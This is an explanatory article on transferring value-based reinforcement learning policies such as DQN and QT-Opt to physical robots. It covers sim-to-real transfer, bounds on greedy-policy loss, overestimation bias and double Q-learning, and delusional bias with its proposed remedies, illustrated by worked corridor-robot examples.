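# Transferring value-based reinforcement learning policies to physical robots

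## Q-functions, greedy policies and the robots they control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In value-based methods, the program learns to predict how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and takes the action with the highest prediction. The best-known example is the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and outscored humans at several of them. The same method can be used to steer a wheeled robot or close a gripper. A policy is the rule that determines what a robot does from what it senses, and transfer means getting a policy learned in a simulator or from recorded data to work on a real robot.

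Transferring a policy to a physical robot is harder than the record in games suggests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo et al., 2024), a survey of systems that have worked on hardware, notes that the most notable successes of deep reinforcement learning came in simulation or games, where a program can practise for as long as needed. A robot gets much less practice, and a wrong prediction makes it move the wrong way.

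### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a small wheeled robot is in the middle lane of a corridor, with a charging dock three metres ahead and a trolley parked immediately to its right. At each step it can go straight, steer left or steer right. Going straight brings it one metre closer to the dock. Steering left or right moves it one lane sideways and, for simplicity, no closer to the dock.

The state is the information about the situation that the policy uses, here the robot's lane and its distance from the dock. The reward is the number that follows each action: 1 for docking, −1 for hitting the trolley (which ends the run) and 0 for everything else. The discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

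The Q-function, Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For the middle lane the correct values are these:

| Distance to dock | Steer left | Go straight | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.66 | 0.81 | −1.00 |
| 2 m | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 1 m | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so this robot drives straight to the dock. At three metres the action gap, the difference in true value between the best and second-best action, is about 0.15. If the learned values for "left" and "straight" are off by more than that in the wrong direction, the robot makes a detour of two extra steps. Only an error of more than 1.81 would send it into the trolley.

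Q-values also depend on γ, as Murphy (2025) shows with a similar one-dimensional grid in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value. With γ = 1, every action that still leaves the goal within reach scores the same, so "left" and "straight" in the corridor would both score 1 and a greedy policy would not favor the faster route.

Nobody hands the robot this table. It builds one up through backups, training steps that each set a Q-value from the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state:

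Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, and η the learning rate, which sets how far the old value moves. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If η = 1 and all values start at zero, the first straight run to the dock changes only the value at one metre, which becomes 1. The second run raises the value at two metres to 0.9, and the third raises the value at three metres to 0.81.

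Q-learning can use data from any source, such as an older version of the policy, a hand-written script or another robot, because the backup uses the best next action regardless of what the robot did next. This is called off-policy learning, and it is the main reason to use Q-functions when data are hard to collect. The data still have to cover the alternative actions, since a robot that only went straight would learn nothing about the other two columns. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the policy takes a random action with some small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. In the corridor, the robot can learn from its own experience that "right" is worth −1 only by hitting the trolley.

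A table can hold the Q-values for a handful of states, but a camera image has far too many possible values, so a neural network estimates the Q-values instead, including those for images it has never received before. DQN keeps past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. It computes the right-hand side of the backup with an older copy of the network so that the target does not shift at every update. Murphy notes that tabular Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate decays properly, whereas with a network the values may diverge. Backups can also rely on a combination of actions that no policy the network can express would take, an error called delusional bias.

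### When the actions are continuous

With three steering actions, a greedy policy only has to compare three Q-values to find the highest. A robot arm usually accepts continuous commands (move the gripper 2.3 cm left, rotate it 11 degrees), and no program can score each of the infinitely many options. Designers have two main ways to handle this.

A value-based policy can choose its action by searching over candidates. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) describes a grasping system whose network takes a camera image and one candidate action and returns one Q-value. For each decision, the program draws 64 candidate actions, scores them, fits a Gaussian distribution to the best six, then draws and scores 64 more from that distribution, which takes 128 network evaluations per movement. The same search is used to find the maximum inside the backup during training. The resulting policy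 is greedy, up to the accuracy of the search.

Engineers can also train a second network, the actor, to output the action that the Q-function scores highest. In this actor-critic arrangement, the Q-function is the critic. DDPG, TD3 and SAC are the actor-critic algorithms mentioned most in robotics papers. Each decision takes one evaluation of the actor network, and the robot can run without the critic after training. The critic's errors still affect the robot's actions, because the actor has learned to favour actions that the critic overrated.

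Kalashnikov and colleagues chose search because they considered actor-critic training notoriously unstable, which is a serious drawback when each round of retuning is a large and expensive job. They also rejected a third option, restricting the Q-function to a simple shape whose maximum can be calculated with a formula. The Q-function for grasping does not have such a shape, because its value is high for reaching towards either of two objects and low for reaching into the gap between them.

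### Policy-gradient methods, the usual comparison

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the best-known policy-gradient method in robotics. Its network outputs a probability distribution over actions. The program runs the policy, adds up the reward that followed each action, and adjusts the network to make actions that did better than expected more probable. It never searches for the action with the highest Q-value. PPO normally also learns a value estimate, V(s), for the state as a whole, which it uses mainly to set that expectation. Murphy also calls this arrangement actor-critic. The narrower sense of the term covers DDPG, TD3 and SAC, in which the critic is a Q-function and the actor learns by maximising it.

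PPO needs a lot of data because it is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from what the current policy has just done, and each batch soon becomes outdated. This hardly matters in a fast simulator, but for grasping with real arms, Kalashnikov and colleagues considered it prohibitive to gather fresh experience on a wide range of objects after every update. However, Tang and colleagues report that researchers often prefer on-policy methods because they are less sensitive to poorly chosen training settings, and that off-policy methods are often less stable because their data come from behaviour unlike that of the policy being trained.

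### From camera to motor

On a robot, the Q-network takes input from cameras and joint sensors and picks an action, commonly a few to a few tens of times a second. A low-level controller turns that action into joint or wheel commands at a much higher rate, and the motors carry them out. Some robots also have a safety filter between the policy and the motors, which blocks or alters actions judged unsafe.

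In QT-Opt the input is a colour image of 472 by 472 pixels from a camera over the robot's shoulder, plus two readings: whether the gripper is open, and how high it is. An action consists of a displacement of the gripper in three dimensions, a rotation about the vertical, a command to open or close, and a signal to stop. The robot captures the state, selects an action, executes it and repeats, for at most 20 steps per grasp. Including the two readings improved performance considerably, even though the image in principle already shows both. Kalashnikov and colleagues compared policies trained on recorded data alone and, on the real arms, measured 53% successful grasps with only the image, 58% with the gripper reading added and 70% with the height as well.

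Tang and colleagues classify policies by the level of their actions in this chain. Low-level actions, which are joint torques or wheel speeds, give the policy the finest control, but the network must choose them at the joints' fast control rate, and each task requires many more decisions. Mid-level actions include gripper poses and body velocities, which a separate controller converts into joint commands. High-level actions are whole skills, such as grasping a particular object.

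The higher the level at which a policy controls a robot, the more it relies on the robot's own software to carry out its actions. In *A Simulation Pipeline to Facilitate Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Silveira, Marshall and Givigi (2025) trained an actor-critic policy for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The policy outputs forward, sideways and turning velocities, and Spot's software works out the gait and foot placement. Spot does not move at exactly the commanded velocity, so before training they sent it a grid of velocity commands, measured its movement with a motion-capture system, and fitted a third-order polynomial that maps commanded velocity to measured velocity. Their simulator then moved the virtual robot at the fitted velocity. Without this correction, the critic would have learned the value of movements that Spot cannot make.

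### Three routes onto hardware

Tang and colleagues distinguish three ways of getting a learned policy onto a robot. In zero-shot transfer, the policy is trained entirely in a simulator and then runs on the robot unchanged. In few-shot transfer, the policy starts in a simulator and continues to learn from limited experience on the robot. In the third, the policy is trained only on real data, recorded beforehand or gathered as the robot learns.

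The first two face the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a simulator-trained policy runs on hardware. One remedy is to measure the robot and correct the simulator, as with Spot. Another is domain randomisation, training across many randomly varied simulators in the hope that the real robot will resemble one of them. Silveira and colleagues describe a robot-arm project that varied 95 parameters, including friction, link masses, noise levels and table size, and needed no further training on the real arm. Their own pipeline runs from a bare kinematic model through a high-fidelity simulator to the robot, and a policy that fails at one stage can go back to an earlier one.

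QT-Opt's designers used simulation to try out ideas and settings, but they trained every policy they ran on the real arms only on real data. They collected 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, using seven arms for a total of about 800 robot-hours. They found that learning in the real world generally took much more data and time than in their simulator, and attributed this to greater visual variety, real physics and unmodelled properties of the robot.

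Researchers' choice of training method depends heavily on the task. In the tables of Tang and colleagues, 36 of 41 papers on locomotion used zero-shot transfer, and only six used an off-policy method at any stage. In manipulation, 21 papers reported training without a simulator and 17 used zero-shot transfer, while off-policy methods outnumbered on-policy ones by 24 to nine. Tang and colleagues explain that walking is comparatively easy to simulate and to reward at every time step, while contact with varied objects is not. The most mature systems were mostly zero-shot and on-policy. As of 2024, the strongest evidence for simulator-trained robots therefore came largely from PPO and related methods, and it does not automatically apply to policies that maximise a Q-function.

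### What differs from a simulator

The equations above assume that an action takes effect in the same state the robot read when choosing it. On hardware, the camera, the network and the motors each add delay. At one metre per second, a total lag of 0.2 seconds means the corridor robot travels 20 cm before its chosen steering begins, and by then a different action may be best. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes large or unknown delays in actuators, sensors and rewards among nine obstacles to practical use. Its successor, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), adds that physical systems are noisy and change over time. When wear loosens a gearbox or reduces a tyre's grip, for example, the Q-values still reflect how the robot behaved before.

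Even the reward has to be measured on a physical robot. A simulator can look up whether the gripper holds an object, but QT-Opt had to compare photographs taken before and after the arm dropped whatever it was holding back into the bin. When Kalashnikov and colleagues checked 28 grasps that the system had marked as failures, they found that three had succeeded.

Simulated runs can also be restarted on command. QT-Opt's robots needed almost no effort to reset because they dropped the object back into the bin, but people still had to swap the training objects every four hours during business hours, and a hardware fault could halt an arm for hours if no operator was present. Two-legged robots are harder to reset because many of them cannot get up after a fall. Tang and colleagues suggest this is a likely reason so few bipeds have learned on real hardware.

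Random exploration is riskier on some robots than on others. When the learned QT-Opt policy collected data, it took a random action 20% of the time. This is tolerable for a light gripper over a bin, within hard limits on where the arm may go. Random actions are more dangerous when they steer a car or move a robot beside a person. Tang and colleagues found no working alternative to having a human ready to intervene during safety-critical learning on real machines. Their example is a car that learned to follow a lane by maximising how far it got before its safety driver had to step in.

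## What theory proves about acting on an inaccurate Q-function

A greedy policy chooses the action with the highest Q-value, even though a network's Q-values are never exactly right. Several proofs limit how much reward the policy can lose as a result. They deal with rewards and probabilities rather than robots, but they help explain which errors in a Q-function matter when a robot carries out the chosen action.

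### The greedy-loss bound

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) tightened an earlier result by Bertsekas and extended it to Q-learning. If the Q-function is within ε of the correct value for every state and action, the greedy policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of discounted reward compared with the best possible policy, from any starting state. This ε is unrelated to the one in ε-greedy exploration.

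The proof is short. Take the state in which the greedy policy loses most, and call that loss L. Let a be the best action there and b the action that the greedy policy picks. The learned value of b is at least as high as that of a. Since the value of a can be at most ε too low and the value of b at most ε too high, a is really better than b by at most 2ε. That is the cost of this one choice. The robot then arrives in some other state, where it can again lose at most L, discounted to γL. So

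L ≤ 2ε + γL, and therefore L ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.1/0.1 = 1.0. In a task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, no policy can lose more than 1.0, so the bound is compatible with a robot that fails every time. With γ = 0.99, ε would have to be below 0.005 for the bound to rule out total failure.

The bound cannot be tightened in general, because some tasks reach it. In one such task, a machine chooses between two settings at every step and stays in the same state either way. The first setting gives a reward of 0.1 and the second gives none. With γ = 0.9, the correct Q-values are 1.0 and 0.9. If the estimate for the first is 0.05 too low and the estimate for the second is 0.05 too high, they tie at 0.95, and a policy that always breaks the tie in favor of the second setting loses the full 1.0.

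Nobody can compute ε for a real task either, since that would require the correct values. But Singh and Yee show that if one more exact backup would change no value by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). Substituting this for ε adds a second factor of 1/(1 − γ) to the bound on the loss. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, ε could be as large as 0.5, and the bound on the loss rises to 10.

A small loss in discounted return does not necessarily mean that the robot nearly succeeded. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal on the fiftieth step is worth only 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, at the start, so a robot that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

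### Why a robot can act well on poor values

The greedy policy uses Q-values only to rank actions. In the corridor from the previous section, the action gap in the middle lane is about 0.15 at three metres from the dock, 0.17 at two and 0.19 at one. An error of up to 0.05 in each value can shrink the difference between two actions by at most 0.1, so "straight" still has the highest Q-value at all three distances. The robot drives directly to the dock and its greedy loss is zero, although the bound for the same error is 1.0.

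The greedy action stays the same as long as the error is below half the action gap. The threshold is half the gap because the best action's value may be too low while the second-best action's is too high. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the same rule to count the states at risk, since an error of a given size can change the greedy action only where the gap is at most twice that size. An error that raises all the values in a state equally does not change the greedy action.

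The average reward a robot loses therefore depends on how common small gaps are. Practitioners had often seen near-optimal behaviour from Q-functions that were still far from correct, and Farahmand (2011) offered an explanation in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*. He proved that the average loss grows at most in proportion to the largest error raised to the power 1 + ζ, where ζ is zero or more and is higher when small gaps are rarer. If ζ = 1, halving the largest error cuts the bound to a quarter.

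*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a smaller gap between action values makes the wrong choice more likely but less harmful. According to *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), noise significantly reduces the policy's reward mainly when the gap is about as large as the noise. The 2015 paper adds an exception that matters for robots. Backups can carry errors from one region of the state space to another, so a clearly bad action can look best because it leads to states whose values the network overestimates.

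However, *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) objects that the action gap measures the loss from deviating from the best action just once, while two policies may differ repeatedly. In the corridor, suppose the network wrongly prefers "left" in the middle lane at three metres, which loses 0.15 if it happens once. In the left lane it prefers "right", which is as good as any other action there. The robot then weaves between the two lanes forever, never docks, and loses the whole 0.81.

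One response is to widen the gap in value between the optimal action and the others. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents modified backups that do this while keeping the optimal action optimal, and reports much better greedy policies as a result. A robot's designers can unintentionally shrink the gap, for instance by raising the control rate, because one very short action changes little.

With continuous actions, there is usually no gap in value between the best action and the next best, because a gripper movement of 2.31 cm is worth almost as much as one of 2.30 cm. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) instead uses the rate at which value falls as the action moves away from the best one. Suppose a grasp loses 0.1 in value when it is 1 cm off target and 0.4 when it is 2 cm off. If every Q-value is within 0.05 of the true value, the greedy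 action can be at most 0.1 worse than the best, and so at most 1 cm off. The guarantee is stronger if the error varies smoothly from one action to the next, because neighbouring actions then have similar errors. In this example, halving the rate at which the error varies would halve the maximum distance from the target and cut the maximum loss to a quarter.

### When the simulator has the wrong physics

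The greedy-loss bound takes the error in the Q-values as given. For a policy trained in a simulator, some of that error comes from physics that the simulator gets wrong. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, limits how far the value of one fixed policy can differ between two environments. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

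|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V and V̂ are the policy's values in the two environments, and ε_R is the largest difference in expected reward. ε_T is the largest difference in dynamics, measured by the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible next state. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 2 (no next state in common). If ε_T is measured by total variation distance instead, which is half the L1 norm, the formula has no 2 in the denominator.

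Suppose the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.6 for the corridor robot's wheels, while the real floor gives 0.5. Suppose also that the wheels therefore slip, leaving the robot where it was, on 10% of steps instead of 5%. The probability of moving ahead differs by 0.05 and so does the probability of staying put, which makes ε_T = 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and no error in the reward, the lemma allows the two values to differ by

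0.9 × 0.1 / (2 × 0.01) = 4.5

on a scale that runs up to 10, the value of earning 1 at every step. For a robot driving straight to the dock from three metres, the exact values are easy to work out: 0.797 in the simulator and 0.784 on the real floor. The actual difference is 0.014.

Part of this slack comes from the usual proof. Lobel and Parr point out that it lets the two environments drift apart by the full ε_T at every step, until they differ by more than all the probability there is. They track the overlap instead. After t steps, the two distributions over states still share at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ of their probability, which leads to the bound

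|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

In the friction example, the new formula gives 3.1 instead of 4.5. At γ = 0.99, it gives 83 on a scale that ends at 100, while the old formula gives 495. Lobel and Parr also construct a pair of environments that differ by exactly the amount the new formula gives, so no proof from the same assumptions can give a smaller bound.

A policy optimised in the simulator can fall short of the best possible policy on the robot by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may overestimate the chosen policy's value and underestimate the best policy's value.

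The choice of norm can matter more than the formula. A robot that locks its wheels at 1 metre per second slides 8.5 cm with a friction coefficient of 0.6 and 10.2 cm with 0.5. If both outcomes are certain, they have no next state in common, so the L1 difference is 2, the maximum, however far apart the stopping points are. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability would have to move, here 1.7 cm. Proofs that use it need dynamics in which a small change in position has only a limited effect on what follows. This assumption fits poorly when a robot is about to clip a trolley, because a small change in position can determine whether they collide.

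Luo and colleagues also point out that an engineer can hardly measure ε_R and ε_T, because both are maxima over every state and action. Their second version of the lemma averages the error over recorded data instead, but it has an extra term that grows as the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

Optimisation makes matters worse, because it favours policies that score well due to the simulator's errors. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the result simulation optimisation bias. A policy chosen for scoring best across a limited sample of simulators will, on average, score higher on that sample than across the full range of simulators, even if the errors in parameters such as mass and friction average out to zero. The bias shrinks as the number of randomised simulators grows. Their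 proof is for policy search, which adjusts the policy directly and needs no Q-function, but a similar bias arises in every Q-learning backup.

### Overestimation

Each backup takes the maximum over the estimated values of the next actions. If several actions are equally good and their estimates contain random errors, the maximum tends to be too high. This overestimation bias occurs even when the errors average zero.

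The size of the bias depends on the number of actions, m. If the errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the expected maximum is

∫ x · m φ(x) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. For two actions this equals 1/√π, or about 0.56. For ten it is 1.54. For the 64 candidate actions in each round of QT-Opt's search, it is about 2.34.

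If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 64 equally good actions looks 0.117 better than it is. After discounting by 0.9, this overestimate adds 0.105 to the next Q-value. If the same thing happened at every backup in a task that never ends, the overestimate would grow to 0.105/(1 − 0.9) = 1.05.

The errors of a neural network are not independent, though. One network scores all 64 candidates from the same image, and if it misjudges one gripper position it will probably misjudge the position beside it in the same direction. The part of the error that all candidates share moves every score equally and adds nothing, on average, to the maximum. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, only a fraction √(1 − ρ) of the bias remains:

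| Actions | Independent errors | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

These figures are in standard deviations of the error. In a real network, the correlation will vary between pairs of candidates. QT-Opt's second round has the opposite effect to correlation, because it draws new candidates from the region that scored highest, which may be where the network is most wrong. The figure of 2.34 is best read as a reference point for one round of random candidates.

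Correlation between the errors does not entirely remove the bias. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) proved a lower bound on the bias that does not require independent errors. If m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero without all being zero, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error. For 64 actions and a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the bound is about 0.006.

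Thrun and Schwartz (1993) gave the first account of this overestimation in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. If errors are uniformly distributed between −ε and ε and n actions are equally good, each backup is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. The bias nearly vanishes when one action is clearly best. They therefore expected less trouble in games, where there are often few good moves, than in fine-grained robot navigation, where many small movements lead to similarly good positions.

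They also calculated how accurate a network would have to be. For a 60-step path with five actions and a goal worth 1, they expected Q-learning to fail unless ε was below 0.0094, under pessimistic assumptions about how the bias builds up. In a test with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle, even their most successful function approximator learned nothing useful when γ was 0.98 or higher. With one of the weaker approximators, the learned values often exceeded the correct values by 10 or more, although no correct value could be higher than 1.

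### Double Q-learning and its opposite error

Ordinary Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next action and to value it, so an error that gets an action chosen also inflates its value. Double Q-learning keeps two Q-functions and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it. If their errors are independent, the second Q-function won't systematically overestimate the action chosen with the first. Double DQN gets a similar effect without adding a network. It chooses the action with the current network and values it with the older copy that DQN already keeps. In the Atari experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues, DQN's scores fell in two games just as its overestimates began to rise sharply, while Double DQN was much more stable.

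Double Q-learning tends to underestimate values. The first Q-function sometimes chooses an action that is not the best, and the second then gives an unbiased estimate of that action's lower value. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured this underestimation and the overestimation of ordinary Q-learning. In a small grid world where the starting state was worth about 0.36, Q-learning overestimated it by 14.43 and double Q-learning underestimated it by 7.22. In CartPole, a simulation in which a cart balances a pole, the correct value was about 181. On average, DQN overestimated it by 1,459 and double DQN underestimated it by 132.

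The DQN still balanced the pole well, as expected if most of its error raised the estimated values of both actions by similar amounts. Lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.97 reduced the overestimate to 3.47 without harming performance. This is a simple remedy for tasks where distant rewards matter little.

Underestimation can also trap the learner at a wrong value. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states. In the first, one action pays 1.1 and stays there, while the other pays 1 and leads to the second state, which pays 1 forever. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. Each estimate has a random error of up to 1, much smaller than this gap of 10. Double Q-learning still has two incorrect fixed points, which value the first state at about 100.2 and 101.2. Near the lower one, the two actions' estimated values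 are almost equal, so the errors decide between them and the policy stays only 62% of the time. This keeps the first state's estimated value low, which in turn keeps the two actions' estimates almost equal.

The half-gap rule does not prevent this, because it concerns errors around the correct values and training may never get that close. Ren and colleagues found the same weakness in clipped double Q-learning, which takes the smaller of two estimates and is used in TD3, SAC and QT-Opt. They add that such resting points may only slow learning rather than stop it, as a flat stretch can slow an optimiser.

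### What the bounds leave open about one robot

These bounds are upper limits on the loss, so a bound of 1.0 on a task worth 1 does not mean the robot will fail. The corridor robot with errors of 0.05 loses nothing. To get a useful guarantee for a particular robot, an engineer would need to know the largest error over all states, including states the robot will never enter and states missing from its data, where errors can be very large (extrapolation error). Singh and Yee stated that their result does not show that training will reach a small error. Delusional bias is one reason it may not.

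The proofs also assume that the policy knows the full state and acts on it without delay, which is not quite true of a robot. Engineers can come closer to meeting these assumptions by adding recent actions and images to the state, but the bound then applies to a larger problem with more values to estimate accurately.

Even a tight bound would limit only the average loss of reward, and very different behaviours can have the same average loss. In the corridor, a detour reduces the reward by about 0.15 and a collision by 1.81, so an average loss of 0.1 could mean that the robot takes the detour on about 65% of its runs, or that it hits the trolley on one run in 18.

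## Delusional bias in theory and in Atari experiments, and what it predicts for a robot

The bounds in the previous section assume a Q-function error of a given size. Q-learning can produce such an error even with unlimited data and no noise if the network cannot express every policy. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) identified this error in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* and named it delusional bias. It occurs when the backups used to compute a Q-value rely on a combination of actions that no expressible policy can take. A policy is expressible if it is the network's greedy policy under some setting of its weights.

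Delusional bias arises because each backup in ordinary Q-learning picks the best next action for one state without checking whether a single set of weights could make all the chosen actions greedy at once.

Overestimation bias is a separate error from delusional bias. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that overestimation can also arise when a function is too inflexible to fit the values, so both biases can occur in the same network. But delusional bias can occur without noisy estimates, and double Q-learning does not correct it.

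### Four states and two weights

Lu and colleagues' main example has four states in a row and two actions, here called "advance" and "leave". Advancing leads to the next state, and advancing from state 4 ends the run with a reward of 2. Leaving ends the run with no reward, except in state 1, where it gives a reward of 0.3 and, with probability 0.1, leads to state 4 instead of ending the run. Without discounting, the best plan is to advance four times and collect 2.

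The Q-function has only two weights, w₁ and w₂:

| State | Q-value of leaving | Q-value of advancing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₂ | 0.8w₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8w₁ |
| 3 | 0 | −w₁ |
| 4 | w₂ | −w₁ |

A greedy policy advances in state 2 only if w₁ is positive, and in state 3 only if w₁ is negative. No greedy policy can do both, so none can carry out the best plan. The best greedy policy leaves in state 1 and advances if it lands in state 4. It earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. The weights w₁ = −2 and w₂ = 0.5 produce this policy.

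Q-learning does not find it. With an exploration rate of 0.5, the weights settle at about −0.235 and 0.279. In state 4, leaving then has a Q-value of 0.279 and advancing has only 0.235, so the policy misses the reward of 2 and earns 0.3.

The backups for advancing in states 2 and 3 conflict. As long as w₁ is negative, advancing from state 3 looks worthwhile, so the backup for state 2 uses that action's value, 0.235, as a target. The Q-value for advancing in state 2 is 0.8w₁, or −0.188, so raising it requires raising w₁. But raising w₁ lowers the value of advancing in state 3, which the update used as its target. The reward of 2 in state 4 pushes w₁ down, and training stops where these opposing updates balance.

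Suppose the backup for state 2 instead uses the value of leaving in state 3, the only action there compatible with advancing in state 2. The upward push weakens, and the weights settle at −0.308 and 0.282. Advancing now has the higher Q-value in state 4, and the policy earns the full 0.5. The Q-function still assigns 0.308 to an action worth 2, but it ranks the actions correctly where the ranking affects the return.

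Double Q-learning can converge to the same inferior weights as ordinary Q-learning. If both of its Q-functions have those weights, they select the same actions and assign them the same values, so the updates are the same as in ordinary Q-learning.

The order of the training data also matters. Lu and colleagues consider training on all the transitions from state 4, then on those from states 3, 2 and 1 in turn. If each step fits its data fully, w₁ first goes to −2, then changes to 2.5 when training reaches state 2 and stays there. The Q-function then predicts a reward of 2 for advancing from state 1. The greedy policy advances twice, leaves in state 3 (where advancing has a Q-value of −2.5) and earns nothing.

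An engineer would not necessarily notice the problem from the training error, because the better policy has the larger Bellman error, which is the difference between a Q-value and its backup target. The largest Bellman error in the four states is about 1.8 at the weights Q-learning finds and 3.6 at the weights of the best expressible policy. The error is larger for the best expressible policy because its Q-function badly undervalues advancing in state 2, an action that policy never takes.

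### Divergence and the discounting paradox

Delusional bias can also make weights grow without limit. In another example from Lu and colleagues, a program is in one of two states and can stay or switch to the other. Every reward is zero. Staying has a Q-value of 3w in state 2 and w times a number just above 1 in state 1, while switching has a Q-value of w in both. The greedy policy therefore always stays if w is positive and always switches if w is negative.

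The backup for switching from state 1 uses 3w, the estimated value of staying in state 2, although no expressible policy switches in one state and stays in the other. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the non-greedy action taken on 10% of steps, a weight that starts at 1 grows forever, even though its correct value is 0. If the backup instead uses the value of switching again, the weight shrinks to 0. In other examples, the weights cycle because two incompatible updates keep undoing each other and the learning rate never falls low enough to stop them.

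Lu and colleagues also describe a "discounting paradox", in which training with a discount factor other than the intended one produces a policy that does better under the intended one. Suppose a robot comes to two junctions, and its Q-function is so restricted that the robot must turn the same way at both. At the first junction, the reward is 0.9 for turning left and 1 for turning right. After a left turn, the reward at the second junction is 1 for left and 1.2 for right. After a right turn, it is 1 either way. Turning right twice therefore gives a total reward of 2, compared with 1.9 for turning left twice.

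With γ = 1, the backup for the first left turn assumes a right turn afterwards, for a total of 2.1. Q-learning settles on turning left and earns 1.9. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the robot turns right at both junctions and earns 2.

Lu and colleagues found that tuning the discount factor also helped on some Atari games. This is weak evidence of delusion, since lowering γ also reduces overestimation, as in the earlier CartPole experiment. One NIPS 2018 reviewer of *Non-delusional Q-learning and value-iteration* initially saw no direct link between the paradox and delusional bias, because changing the discount factor changes the problem being solved. The reviewer found a further example in the reply helpful and called the paper potentially ground-breaking.

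### Backups that record their assumptions

Lu and colleagues propose the policy-consistent backup as a remedy. It stores several candidate values for each action, along with the set of weights for which each value is correct, and discards any candidate whose assumptions conflict.

In the four-state example, advancing from state 2 is worth 2 if the policy also advances in states 3 and 4, and 0 if it leaves in state 3. The value of 2 requires a negative w₁, but advancing in state 2 requires a positive one, so the algorithm drops the 2 and keeps the 0. It takes no maximum until the end, when it picks the set of weights with the highest value in the starting state. The Q-learning version ended with eight sets of weights, one for each expressible policy, and the best of them reproduced the correct values of −2 and 0.5.

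Lu and colleagues prove that the method finds the best expressible policy and its true value if the program stores its values in a table and can test exactly whether a combination of actions is expressible. They tried it on small grid worlds with a reward of 10 in the far corner and rewards of 1 and 2 in two other corners. The Q-functions were linear in four or five random features. Classical methods produced policies with a value of zero in nine of ten trials on the 4 × 4 grid and in all ten on the 5 × 5 grid, while the new method came close to the best possible value. But random features are an extreme case because they give neighbouring squares nothing in common, whereas a network trained on camera images usually treats similar images alike.

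The main obstacle is computation time. For a Q-function that is linear in d features, the bound on the time for one sweep grows with the number of states to the power 2d. With 1,000 states, three actions and ten features, the main factor in the bound is 3,000²⁰, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. Real problems may need far fewer candidates than the bound allows. For deep networks, however, even testing whether a combination of actions is expressible is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Another NIPS referee objected that the method is limited on large problems, where function approximation is most needed.

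### A cheaper penalty, tested on Atari games

*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) replaced the exact test with a penalty. The three researchers who wrote the 2018 paper also worked on it, so the main experimental evidence comes from the group that proposed the idea.

When a backup uses the value of an action in the next state s′, the program records that action as σ(s′). In later training, it adds up how far the Q-values of other actions in s′ exceed that of the recorded one:

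C(s′) = Σ max(0, Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, σ(s′)))

The sum is over all actions a. Suppose an earlier backup for the corridor robot used "left" as the greedy action in some state, and the network now assigns values of 0.70 to "left", 0.81 to "straight" and −1.00 to "right". The penalty is 0.11. The program multiplies it by a strength λ and adds it to the usual squared error, so the network can still change its greedy action if the data support the change strongly enough.

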